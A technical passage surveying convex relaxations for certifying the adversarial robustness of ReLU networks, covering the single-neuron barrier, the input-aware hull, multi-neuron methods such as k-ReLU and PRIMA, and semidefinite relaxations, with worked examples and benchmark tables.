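Salman and colleagues used their 22 years of processor time to test whether better solvers would make verifiers much stronger. They solved the triangle programs exactly and compared the results with those from Wong and Kolter's single backward pass, which is fast but looser, and from exact search with a limit of one hour. The table gives their bounds on the share of test images that an attacker could make a network misclassify. The images come from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and each network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

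| Training method and ε | Exact search | Triangle programs | One backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks, 0.03 | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD attacks, 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Relaxed bound, 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on PGD attacks with ε = 0.1, solving the programs exactly lowered the bound by about 10 percentage points. The bound was still at least 27 points too high, and up to 45 points too high if every image on which the search ran out of time was robust. With ε = 0.03, the search determined the true error much more precisely, and the triangle bound was still nearly twice that error.

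Depth is not the only cause, since the one-hidden-layer network described earlier had almost as large a gap. Training also strongly affects the gap. For the network trained to have a low relaxed bound, the triangle programs came within 3 points of the exact answer, and even the fast method came within 4. With the same kind of training at ε = 0.4, the triangle bound was less than half a point too high, but this tight bound is of little use because the network misclassified 68% of the unperturbed test images.

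Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify, and compared it with the smallest radius at which PGD found an error. They used only ten images from each dataset because the programs took so long to solve. Some of their networks have the same width but different depths, so the effect of depth can be seen more directly. The next table gives the average PGD radius divided by the average radius that the triangle programs certified, for MNIST networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer.

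| Training method | 2 hidden layers | 9 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| PGD attacks | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Relaxed bound | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Adding seven layers doubled the ratio for the networks trained on attacks but made no visible difference for those trained on the bound. The true ratios may be somewhat smaller, since PGD can miss errors at smaller radii.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Salman and colleagues reported a ratio between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. Training on the bound did not consistently reduce the ratio. The comparison is a little unfair to that training because the networks had trained with a radius of 8/255, about 0.03, while the test measured their bounds at average radii of 0.05 to 0.09.

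Salman and colleagues concluded that the barrier limits most existing methods, but they did not think it would necessarily stop people from training certifiable networks. It mainly affects people who want to certify a network trained for another purpose.

### No ReLU network computes a maximum with exact triangle bounds

The barrier depends on how a network computes its function, not just on the function itself. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate neurons, for x between −1 and 1, always outputs 0. But the triangle relaxation allows one neuron to output 0.5 at x = 0 while the other outputs 0, so the bounds on the network's output are −0.5 and 0.5. Deleting both neurons leaves the function unchanged and makes the bounds exact.

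Perhaps the running example's margin, 1.2 − max(x1, x2), also has a better form. The example computes the maximum as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), for which the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square instead of 1. An obvious alternative treats the two inputs symmetrically:

max(x1, x2) = 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5 ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5 ReLU(x2 − x1).

Replacing both ReLUs with their chords gives 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5, which again reaches 1.5 at (1, 1).

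Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that for every ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, regardless of its number of layers and neurons, there is a box of inputs on which the triangle relaxation is inexact. The result also applies to every other single-neuron relaxation, because each is at least as loose.

The proof zooms in on a small part of the input space:

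1. A finite ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is linear on each. Some point on the diagonal x1 = x2 therefore has a neighbourhood in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. In a small enough neighbourhood, the computed pre-activation bounds also identify correctly which neurons are stable.
3. All the remaining ReLUs switch at the same place, so they can be merged, layer by layer, into a single ReLU(x1 − x2) plus a linear function. Baader and colleagues show that merging never loosens the triangle bounds.
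4. The only network of this merged form that computes the maximum is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), and its triangle bound is too high.

The bound for this last network exceeds the true maximum by s/2 on a square of side s centred on the diagonal. The excess shrinks as the square gets smaller, but it is always half of the function's range on that square.

The maximum never decreases when an input increases, so its exact range on a box can be found by evaluating it at two corners, one with every input at its lower bound and one with every input at its upper bound. The failure therefore does not happen because the maximum is hard to bound.

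The upper bound is loose because of the second input. A convex function of one input has its largest value on an interval at one of the ends. A ReLU's pre-activation is also at one of its limits there, where the chord touches the ReLU, so the upper bound is exact. At two corners of a square, (0, 0) and (1, 1), the pre-activation x1 − x2 is 0, where the chord is furthest from the ReLU.

### One input, and the special weakness of intervals

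Functions of one input reveal more differences between the relaxations. The next table shows, according to Baader and colleagues, which piecewise linear functions can be represented by at least one ReLU network for which a given relaxation computes exact bounds on every interval. "Open" means the question was unresolved when they wrote.

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
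|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| Linear bounds with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The absolute value shows why interval arithmetic fails on convex functions. It equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and for x between −1 and 1 each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. At most one term is nonzero for any x, but interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. Every other network for the absolute value also has a loose bound on some interval.

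Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, give a classification dataset of three points on a line for which no ReLU network lets interval arithmetic prove all the robustness that the data allow, right up to the boundaries between the classes.

For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that intervals fail even if the regions stay away from the boundaries. The data are points spaced two units apart with alternating labels, and the property to prove is that the network gives the right label to every input within distance α of each point, for some α of at most 1. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, intervals cannot prove this for any one-hidden-layer network. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough. Yet for any number of points, some one-hidden-layer networks are robust on these data.

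The cause is again cancellation. To alternate between the labels, the network's output has to change direction repeatedly. With one hidden layer, a neuron that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x, so neurons that switch on at larger x have to cancel its slope. Interval arithmetic adds the magnitudes of these slopes instead of letting them cancel, and the total becomes too large at one end of the row of points.

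Deeper networks can avoid most of this limitation. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the exact bounds on every box in the region. Interval bounds can therefore come arbitrarily close to the exact bounds for a maximum if one can choose the network.

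The three-point theorem seems unlikely to explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 60% when ordinary accuracy was above 95%, although Mirman and colleagues offer it as an explanation. The theorem only rules out closing the gap between the classes entirely. If the regions around the data points leave any gap between the classes, the approximation theorem guarantees that there is a network that interval analysis can prove correct on all of them. The 35-point shortfall seems more likely to arise because good networks are hard to find by training, or hard to get to generalise, than because they don't exist.

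### Relaxing a whole layer together

Multi-neuron relaxations avoid the barrier in some cases, including the running example. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation starts from the convex set of values that the previous layer may produce. It then takes the convex hull of all input-output pairs that the current layer can have on that set, which is the smallest convex set containing them. This is always exact for a network with one hidden layer, because the margin is a linear function of the hidden values, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull.

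A second hidden layer can break this. Mao, Zhang and Vechev, in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer has two neurons:

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5).

The network then outputs

|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|,

using a second hidden layer with two ReLUs for each absolute value.

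The true minimum is 1. The two first-layer pre-activations sum to −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If both neurons are on, u1 + u2 is therefore at most 1, so the output, 2 − u1 − u2, is at least 1. If either neuron is off, its term alone contributes 1 to the output.

The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the hidden values (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both hidden points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. No input produces (1, 1). The input halfway between the two inputs, (−1, 0), gives the hidden values (0.5, 0.5) and an output of 1. But the relaxation must include (1, 1), so its lower bound on the output is at most 0. The bound is exactly 0 here because the output is a sum of ReLUs and cannot be negative.

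If the network's margin were this output minus 0.5, its true minimum would be 0.5 but the relaxation's lower bound would be −0.5, so the relaxation would fail to certify a robust prediction.

The second hidden layer's constraints cannot correct this error, because they involve only that layer's inputs and outputs and must allow every point that the first layer's relaxation allows. Excluding (1, 1) with a low output would require a constraint that connects the output to values before the first layer's ReLUs. The same failure occurs whenever the first part of a network produces a non-convex set of values and the second part reaches its minimum at a point that is in the set's convex hull but not in the set itself.

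Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that the error can be as large as one likes for any input region with more than one point. Taken alone this means little, since multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000 and the true values too. Their result on relative error is more informative. It uses a single input x between −1 and 1 and the hidden values

u1 = ReLU(x) and u2 = ReLU(1 − x).

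For every x, either u1 = 0 or u1 + u2 = 1, so the product u1(u1 + u2 − 1) is always 0. The convex hull also contains the point (0.5, 1), where the product is 0.25. If the remaining layers approximate 400 times the product to within 0.5, the network's true outputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a range at most 1 wide, but the relaxed range is at least 99 wide. A factor larger than 400 increases the ratio of the relaxed width to the true width.

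### Relaxations that span several layers

In the example, a relaxation that treated the whole network as one block would give the exact minimum. A weaker relaxation takes the convex hull of any r consecutive layers together, where r grows with the network so that it always covers a fixed fraction of the layers, say 90%. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that for every fraction below 100%, there are networks on which the error is arbitrarily large.

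The proof inserts identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between the first hidden layer and the rest of the network. This is where the convex hull added (1, 1). If there are at least r identity layers, no block of r layers can include layers from both sides of them. The blocks before the identity layers can establish only that the hidden values lie in the convex hull. The blocks after them start from copies of these values and cannot exclude any. The relaxation is therefore no tighter than one that handles the two parts separately, and it still includes (1, 1).

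Mao, Zhang and Vechev count each weighted sum and each set of ReLUs as a separate layer, so the example has five layers. For a relaxation that covers half the layers, their formula gives a padded network of 12 layers, including 7 identities, and the relaxation can span 6 layers. For one that covers 90%, it gives 60 layers, including 55 identities, and the relaxation can span 54.

In this example, a verifier using a relaxation that covers 90% of the layers could get an exact bound by deleting the identity layers first. Five layers would remain, the relaxation could span four of them, and the fifth is linear. The theorem limits what the relaxation can do on the network as given, and the proof does not show that networks in use contain long stretches of layers that block information in this way.

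Mao, Zhang and Vechev call the result a universal convex barrier and argue that "single-neuron barrier" was always a misnomer. They extend the result to networks with sigmoid and tanh activations and have checked their proofs in Lean.

The universal barrier holds no matter how much computation each block receives, but it applies only to convex relaxations that stop short of the network's full depth. A relaxation that spans every layer can be exact, because the convex hull of the whole network's inputs and outputs has the true minimum. However, finding that hull is as hard as verifying the network. Assuming P ≠ NP, which is unproved, the hardness theorem of Froese and colleagues also rules out any fast approximation that works on all networks, whatever method it uses.

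Both limits concern worst-case networks, so they don't show how loose a strong multi-neuron relaxation would be on an ordinary image classifier. Salman and colleagues measured looseness on trained networks, but only for relaxations that treat one neuron at a time.

### Rewriting the network so that the bounds are exact

The result reverses if the network is chosen after the relaxation. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that for every ReLU network and every input region with flat sides, such as a box, there is another ReLU network that computes the same outputs on that region and for which the strongest layer-wise relaxation gives exact bounds.

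Their construction adds a few neurons at the end. If y is the original output, m its true minimum and n its true maximum, the new output is

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This equals y whenever y is between m and n, so it changes nothing for real inputs. Values outside that range can come only from the relaxation's extra points, and the new neurons clip them to m or n. The relaxation preserves the clipping because it treats the two ReLUs together. Their pre-activations always differ by n − m, so their outputs differ by between 0 and n − m. This constraint is linear, so it also holds on the convex hull.

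In the example with the point (1, 1), the true outputs range from 1 to 2, and the added neurons compute 1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 2). This maps the false value y = 0 to 1, so the lower bound is exact. But constructing these neurons requires already knowing the lower bound of 1, which the verifier was trying to find. Mao, Zhang and Vechev acknowledge that this makes the transformation impractical, and they present the theorem as a result about which functions networks can express while keeping exact bounds.

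They also present it as something that no single-neuron relaxation can match, citing the theorem about the maximum. That comparison does not hold up, because the two theorems ask for different things. Baader and colleagues require one network to have exact bounds on every box. The rewriting theorem fixes a single region in advance and builds a network for that region alone. Under this weaker requirement, plain intervals are enough. One only has to nest the added neurons instead of placing them side by side:

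n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m)).

The inner ReLU's output cannot be negative, so the outer ReLU's input is at most n − m and its output is between 0 and n − m. Interval arithmetic therefore gives a range from m to n, however loose the interval for y was. Baader and colleagues use the same nested form to build step functions with exact interval bounds.

The running example shows the difference between the two requirements. On the unit square, the margin also equals

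0.2 + ReLU(1 − x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2)),

because the larger input is never above 1. A ReLU's output is never negative, so even intervals now give the exact lower bound of 0.2, where the original form gave −0.8. On the smaller square where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the true minimum is 0.7. There the outer ReLU is always on and clips nothing, and the triangle relaxation gives only 0.45. The new form is exact on the one square it was designed for.

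Multi-neuron relaxations have an advantage over single-neuron ones, as the usual network for the maximum of two inputs, x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows. A constraint that relates the ReLU's output to both inputs, not just their difference, bounds this network exactly on every box, and finding it doesn't require knowing the answer beforehand. However, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* notes that adding such constraints for every neuron makes verification much slower.

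## Relaxing several inputs or neurons together

Because the triangle relaxation relates each neuron's output only to its own pre-activation z, it ignores two kinds of information: the separate inputs that make up z, and the other neurons in the layer. Linear constraints that restore either kind can give tighter bounds than the single-neuron barrier allows. (Quadratic constraints can too, but a linear programming solver cannot handle them.)

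### Relaxing a ReLU together with its inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) treats the weighted sum and the ReLU as a single function of the neuron's inputs. Each input has a lower and an upper limit, so the inputs lie in a box. The relaxation, which can be called the input-aware hull, is the smallest convex set that contains every point of the box paired with the neuron's output at that point.

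In the running example, h = ReLU(x1 − x2) is never above x1, because x2 is at least 0. It is also never above 1 − x2, because x1 is at most 1. This gives two new inequalities:

h ≤ x1 and h ≤ 1 − x2.

Their average is h ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5, which is the chord, so together they are at least as strong as the triangle's upper side. The second inequality also excludes the triangle program's false minimum, at x1 = x2 = 1 with h = 0.5, because it requires h ≤ 0 there. Substituting 1 − x2 for h in the margin gives

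1.2 − x2 − (1 − x2) = 0.2,

which is the true minimum. One linear inequality therefore certifies the prediction on the whole square.

The general theorem is easiest to state with two quantities for each input. Let r_i be the most that input i can change z, which is the absolute value of its weight times the width of its range. Let t_i be the input's position in that range, from 0 at the end that makes z smallest to 1 at the end that makes z largest. For a set I of inputs, let s(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at position 0 and all the others are at position 1. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the input-aware hull of an unstable neuron consists of h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper bounds

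h ≤ Σ r_i t_i + s(I) t_k, summing over the inputs i in I.

There is one such bound for each pair of a set I and an input k outside it with s(I) ≥ 0 and s(I ∪ {k}) < 0. In the example, r_1 = r_2 = 1, t_1 = x1 and t_2 = 1 − x2. Moving either input alone to position 0 lowers z from 1 to 0, and moving both lowers it to −1. The two possible choices of I and k give the two inequalities above.

To check that these bounds are valid, it is enough to compare the two sides at the corners of the box, where every t_i is 0 or 1, because the ReLU's output is a convex function of the inputs and the right-hand side is linear. The right-hand side is never negative, so it only has to be at least z. For fixed positions of k and the inputs in I, z is largest when all the other inputs are at position 1. If t_k = 1, this largest value is Σ r_i t_i + s(I), which equals the bound. If t_k = 0, it is lower by r_k,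 and since r_k is greater than s(I), it is less than Σ r_i t_i, which is the bound in this case. Proving that the hull needs no further inequalities is harder and uses results about submodular set functions.

A neuron with d nonzero weights has at least d upper-bound inequalities and at most ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ inputs from d. This maximum is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten, and about 5 × 10^30 for a hundred. The count reaches this maximum when about half the inputs have to move before z changes sign, because very many sets of that size then qualify.

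The advantage over the triangle can also grow with the number of inputs. Suppose z is the sum of half of n inputs minus the sum of the other half, and each input lies between 0 and 1. When every input is 1, both z and the true output are 0. At that point the triangle allows an output as large as n/4, but one of the new inequalities allows only 0.

### Finding the most violated inequality by sorting

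A solver doesn't have to write down all of these inequalities. At any proposed solution, it only needs to know which one gives the lowest upper bound on h, and sorting finds it:

1. Compute the position t_i of each input and sort the inputs from the smallest t_i to the largest.
2. Start with the total u, the largest possible z. Go through the inputs in order, subtracting r_i from the total and putting the input in I.
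3. Stop at the first input that would make the total negative. That input is k.

This works because each right-hand side is a weighted sum of the t_i whose weights add up to u, with the weight on each t_i at most r_i. The sum is smallest when the smallest t_i receive as much weight as possible. If the proposed h is no higher than the resulting bound, it satisfies all the inequalities. Otherwise, the solver has found the inequality that h violates most.

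At the false minimum (1, 1) of the running example, t_1 = 1 and t_2 = 0. All the weight goes to t_2, which gives h ≤ 1 − x2.

Sorting n inputs takes time proportional to n log n, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a method that takes time proportional to n. A linear program with the input-aware hull of every neuron can therefore be solved in polynomial time, even though it may have exponentially many constraints.

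Two verifiers, OptC2V and FastC2V, use this result. OptC2V solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves the program again, for three rounds in all. FastC2V, which uses no linear programming, runs a backward pass with DeepPoly's lines and then a forward pass to recover the values of h at the relaxed optimum. Where those values violate a new inequality, FastC2V replaces the neuron's upper line with that inequality and repeats the backward pass. On the running example, this raises the bound from −0.3 to 0.2 in one step.

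The main test used the first 1,000 MNIST test images, leaving out those that a network misclassified. The table shows how many images each method certified on two networks with ordinary training, and the average time per image. One network has six layers of 100 neurons and was tested with ε = 0.026. The other has nine layers of 200 neurons and was tested with ε = 0.015.

| Method | 6×100: certified | 6×100: seconds | 9×200: certified | 9×200: seconds |
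|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 | 259 | 5.6 |
| Triangle programs | 201 | 50.5 | 307 | 2,824.7 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 | 392 | 57.2 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 | 528 | 3,450.7 |
| Ceiling from attacks | 842 | – | 911 | – |

On the smaller network, OptC2V certified more than twice as many images as the triangle programs, but only about half as many as the number for which gradient descent from 100 random starting points found no error. That number is an upper bound, so fewer images may be robust.

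Although FastC2V uses only one upper and one lower line for each neuron, it certified more images than the full triangle programs on six of the seven networks tested, and took less time on all seven. Choosing the upper line well usually helped more than solving exactly with the chord as the upper line. The exception was a network trained to be easy to certify, where the triangle programs certified 743 images and FastC2V certified 691.

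### Sparse dual solvers for GPUs

OptC2V took nearly an hour per image on the larger network, partly because it relied on a general-purpose solver running on a CPU. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) solves the dual problem on a GPU instead. Each inequality has its own multiplier, so the dual can have exponentially many variables. But any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so a solver can leave almost all of them at zero.

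De Palma and colleagues' first solver, Active Set, starts with only the multipliers of the triangle relaxation and improves them by gradient ascent. Every few hundred steps, it finds the inequalities that the current solution violates most and adds their multipliers before continuing. This search requires no sorting because the solver keeps the big-M switch δ, which represents how far a neuron is on, as a variable. Input i then belongs in I exactly when t_i ≤ δ, and a GPU can make this comparison for every weight in a layer at once.

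Active Set needs more memory with each inequality it adds. A second solver, Saddle Point, avoids this by storing a few totals for each neuron instead of the individual multipliers. At each step, at most one of a neuron's exponentially many multipliers needs new computation, so updating the totals is fast. The method has to cap the sum of each neuron's multipliers, and a cap that is too low can exclude the best bound.

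De Palma and colleagues also found that the new inequalities should not replace the pre-activation bounds. Without those bounds, the result can be looser than the triangle's, because the input-aware hull allows the inputs to be anywhere in their box, while earlier layers may rule out some combinations. Suppose the upper bound on z in the running example were 0.1. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, the chord would then limit h to about 0.09, while the new inequalities would still allow 0.5.

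On a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, Active Set gave better average bounds than Gurobi did with one new inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Active Set also gave better bounds in less time when it ran on a CPU, so the GPU was not the only reason for its advantage.

The tighter bounds also helped a complete verifier that splits the problem into cases. De Palma and colleagues tested it on 100 true properties of a network with 3,172 ReLUs, allowing one hour each. With a dual solver for the triangle relaxation, the verifier examined an average of 68,582 cases per property and timed out on 19 properties. With 100 steps of Active Set per case, it examined an average of 9,472 cases and timed out on 7 properties.

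Further tightening reduced verification time only up to a point. When the verifier used Active Set only for the harder cases, it averaged 415 seconds per property with 100 steps, 360 with 600 and 463 with 1,650.

### Joint constraints on groups of ReLUs

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduces k-ReLU, which relaxes k neurons of the same layer jointly to capture dependencies between them that are lost when each neuron is relaxed separately. With k = 1, it is the triangle relaxation.

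They illustrate it with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, but they cannot both be extreme at once, because |z1| + |z2| is never above 2. For any ReLU, 2h − z equals |z|, so this limit is also a linear constraint on the outputs:

2h1 + 2h2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2.

Adding the two chords gives an upper bound of only 4 for the same expression. Suppose the next layer computes h1 + 2h2 and we want to prove that this never exceeds 4. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 5, while the joint constraint gives exactly 4. Roth describes the general pattern, in which extra bounds that relate the pre-activations become extra bounds on the outputs.

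If the pre-activations could take every combination of values in their box, relaxing the neurons jointly would gain nothing, since the joint hull would just combine the separate triangles. The method therefore has to find relationships between the pre-activations first:

1. Sort the neurons by the area of their triangles and group those with the largest areas together.
2. For each group, bound every sum of pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 linear constraints, which form a shape called an octahedron.
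3. Cut the octahedron into 2^k pieces, one for each combination of neurons being on or off. Within each piece, every output is a linear function of its pre-activation.
4. Compute the convex hull of all the pieces, in a space with k pre-activations and k outputs.
5. Add the hull's constraints to the linear program.

The hull is the expensive step, because computing it can take time exponential in k. The amount of work grows quickly in other ways as well:

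| Group size k | Input constraints | On/off cases | Dimensions of the hull | Possible groups among 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 8 | 3,921,225 |
| 5 | 242 | 32 | 10 | 75,287,520 |

Singh and colleagues compute exact convex hulls only for groups of two or three neurons. For a group of five, they compute the hull of each of the ten subsets of three neurons and combine the constraints.

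On the 9×200 network, the box containing all ten outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10^14 with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. The volume is the product of ten output ranges, so it shrinks much more than each range does. On average, each output's range was about 5 times narrower with pairs than with separate triangles, and about 8 times narrower with groups of three.

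On 100 images with a small convolutional network, the verifier kPoly certified 20 using separate triangles and 35 using joint constraints. With randomly grouped neurons, it computed worse bounds but still certified 34, so the choice of groups had little effect on the number certified in this test. The gains were smaller on networks with robust training. On four such networks, kPoly certified 2 to 40 more images than DeepPoly, out of 290 to 929 per network.

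### Many overlapping groups with approximate hulls

Exact hulls take so long to compute that k-ReLU can use only a few groups, most of which share no neurons. It therefore misses most of the relationships between neurons in different groups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) uses many small overlapping groups, typically of three or four neurons, and limits how many neurons any two groups may share.

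One way PRIMA makes this computation tractable is by adding the outputs to the hull one at a time. For a pair of neurons, it first splits the octahedron into four pieces by cutting it where each pre-activation is zero. It adds the second neuron's output and joins the pieces in pairs, then adds the first neuron's output and joins the two results. Most of the joins are therefore done in fewer dimensions than the final hull has.

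PRIMA also replaces exact hulls with slightly larger approximations, which are still sound and take polynomial time to compute. In an earlier version of the paper, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) say that these changes allow up to a hundred times as many groups.

PRIMA also handles other activations by replacing the exact linear pieces with linear bounds. According to Müller and colleagues, it certified up to 20% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% on sigmoid networks and 34% on tanh networks. It also bounded the output of a self-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

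*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) adds PRIMA's constraints to a complete verifier. Other methods derive joint constraints from cases already examined during the search.

### Joint constraints for a few chosen neurons

Joint constraints may be worth computing for only a few neurons. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, published in May 2026, Shmuel and Katz compute them for selected groups of two or three neurons and use single-neuron bounds for the rest.

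Search-based verifiers have rules for choosing which neuron to split into on and off cases. Shmuel and Katz adapt one of these rules to score each unstable neuron by its estimated effect on the output bounds. They then select the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

This method fixes the directions of the constraints in advance instead of computing a convex hull. Each constraint has coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, with at least two nonzero, which gives 4 combinations for two neurons and 20 for three. An optimiser then finds how tight each constraint can be. To tighten the constraints further, the method repeats the calculation for every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the loosest result, which is valid in all of them. Linear programs use the new constraints to tighten the bounds of other neurons, and this process can repeat up to ten times.

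In the paper's worked example, the property holds if the output is never negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15, which is too low to prove the property. Adding eight constraints on one pair of neurons raises the bound to 0.1, which proves it. Adding constraints on more neurons does not raise the bound further.

Shmuel and Katz tested the method in Marabou, a complete verifier, on 344 queries about six digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. They used it only before the search began, because repeating it for every case would have taken too long. Marabou solved 301 queries with the partial method, 202 with DeepPoly alone and 94 with joint constraints for nearly all neurons.

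The partial method solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, 65 of them on a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons. The version with joint constraints for nearly all neurons usually ran out of time, but it solved all 36 queries on one network that includes multiplication and softmax, where the partial method solved 29. Shmuel and Katz wrote that version themselves and did not compare their method with PRIMA or k-ReLU. None of the networks had more than 800 hidden neurons, so the results don't show how well the method works on large networks.

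### What each approach captures and misses

The input-aware hull and joint constraints capture different relationships, and each can fail completely where the other is exact.

The running example has only one ReLU, so k-ReLU has nothing to group it with and gives the triangle's bound of −0.3. If a second, always-on neuron carries x2, grouping the two neurons gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1 and the exact margin of 0.2. But k-ReLU groups neurons by the area of their triangles, and a stable neuron's triangle has no area, so this rule would not favor that group. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* notes that k-ReLU sometimes reduces to the triangle. Its theorems therefore cover a stronger version, in which a constraint on k outputs can involve all of the layer's pre-activations.

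For the earlier network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate neurons, relaxing the neurons jointly tightens the bounds, but using the input-aware hull of each neuron does not. Each neuron has a single input, so its input-aware hull is the triangle. A joint relaxation includes the constraint z1 = z2, which forces h1 = h2 and gives an output of exactly 0.

The input-aware hull also treats the neuron's inputs as independent, so it can capture interactions across only one layer's weighted sums at a time, as Müller and colleagues point out. Joint constraints can capture relationships that arise in earlier layers if the bounds on sums of pre-activations reflect them. Neither approach is exact for all networks, because even the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is not.

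OptC2V and kPoly performed similarly on the seven networks where Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared them. OptC2V certified more images on five, including 436 against 347 on a small convolutional network. kPoly certified 12 more on the 6×100 network and one more on a CIFAR-10 network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints, because kPoly also used an exact encoding for the second layer of the fully connected networks. The verifiers ran on different machines, but kPoly averaged 464 seconds per image on the 9×200 network, far less than OptC2V's 3,451. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, since their inequalities don't use correlations between neurons in the same layer.

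## Semidefinite and other conic relaxations

A relaxation can also constrain products of variables, such as x1x2 or hx1, to capture how two quantities vary together, which the triangle relaxation does not do. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses this idea in a relaxation that applies to any ReLU network. This relaxation can be far tighter than the triangle, but it takes much longer to solve, and most later work has tried to reduce the solving time.

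### The ReLU as a quadratic equation

A ReLU's output satisfies three conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

The equation forces h to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two, so together the conditions are exact. Limits on the inputs can also be written as quadratic constraints. For example, x1 lies between 0 and 1 exactly when x1(1 − x1) ≥ 0, or x1² ≤ x1.

The next step, called lifting, gives every product its own variable. For the running example, list the quantities 1, x1, x2 and h, and let P be the four-by-four table of their products. Write P(x1x2) for the entry that stands for x1x2, and so on. The quadratic conditions become linear in these entries:

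P(h²) = P(hx1) − P(hx2), P(x1²) ≤ x1 and P(x2²) ≤ x2.

A real input produces a table with two further properties. It has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first. It is also positive semidefinite, meaning that the value P gives for the square of any weighted sum of the four quantities is never negative. The relaxation drops the rank-one condition because it is not convex. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear function of a matrix's entries, subject to linear constraints and positive semidefiniteness. Solvers can do this in polynomial time.

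Each remaining matrix contains the means of some random variables x1, x2 and h, and the means of their products. The relaxation therefore requires the ReLU's equation to hold only on average. But the mean of a square is never below the square of the mean, so P(x1²) must be at least the square of the mean of x1.

### What the products rule out

That rule excludes the triangle program's false minimum, x1 = x2 = 1 with h = 0.5. At this point P(x1²) must be at least 1 and at most 1, so x1 has zero variance, and the same holds for x2. P(hx1) and P(hx2) must then equal h, so P(h²) = 0 and h = 0.

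At other points the relaxation still leaves some error. Because P(h²) = P(hz), the mean of (h − z/2)² is P(z²)/4, and therefore

h ≤ ½(z + √P(z²)).

The true output is ½(z + √(z²)), so h can be too high only if P(z²) exceeds z², which means that z varies around its mean. In the example, the input constraints limit this variation. Let s = x1 + x2. Then P(z²) + P(s²) = 2P(x1²) + 2P(x2²) ≤ 2s, and P(s²) ≥ s², so P(z²) ≤ 2s − s². This gives

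x2 + h ≤ ½(s + √(2s − s²)).

The right-hand side is at most (1 + √2)/2, about 1.207, and the relaxation attains this value. The margin bound is therefore 1.2 − 1.207 = −0.007, and the loss bound is about 0.697. This margin bound is much better than the triangle's −0.3, but it is still slightly negative, so it does not certify the prediction. The input-aware hull gives the exact margin, 0.2, with one linear inequality, so a semidefinite relaxation is not always tighter than a linear one.

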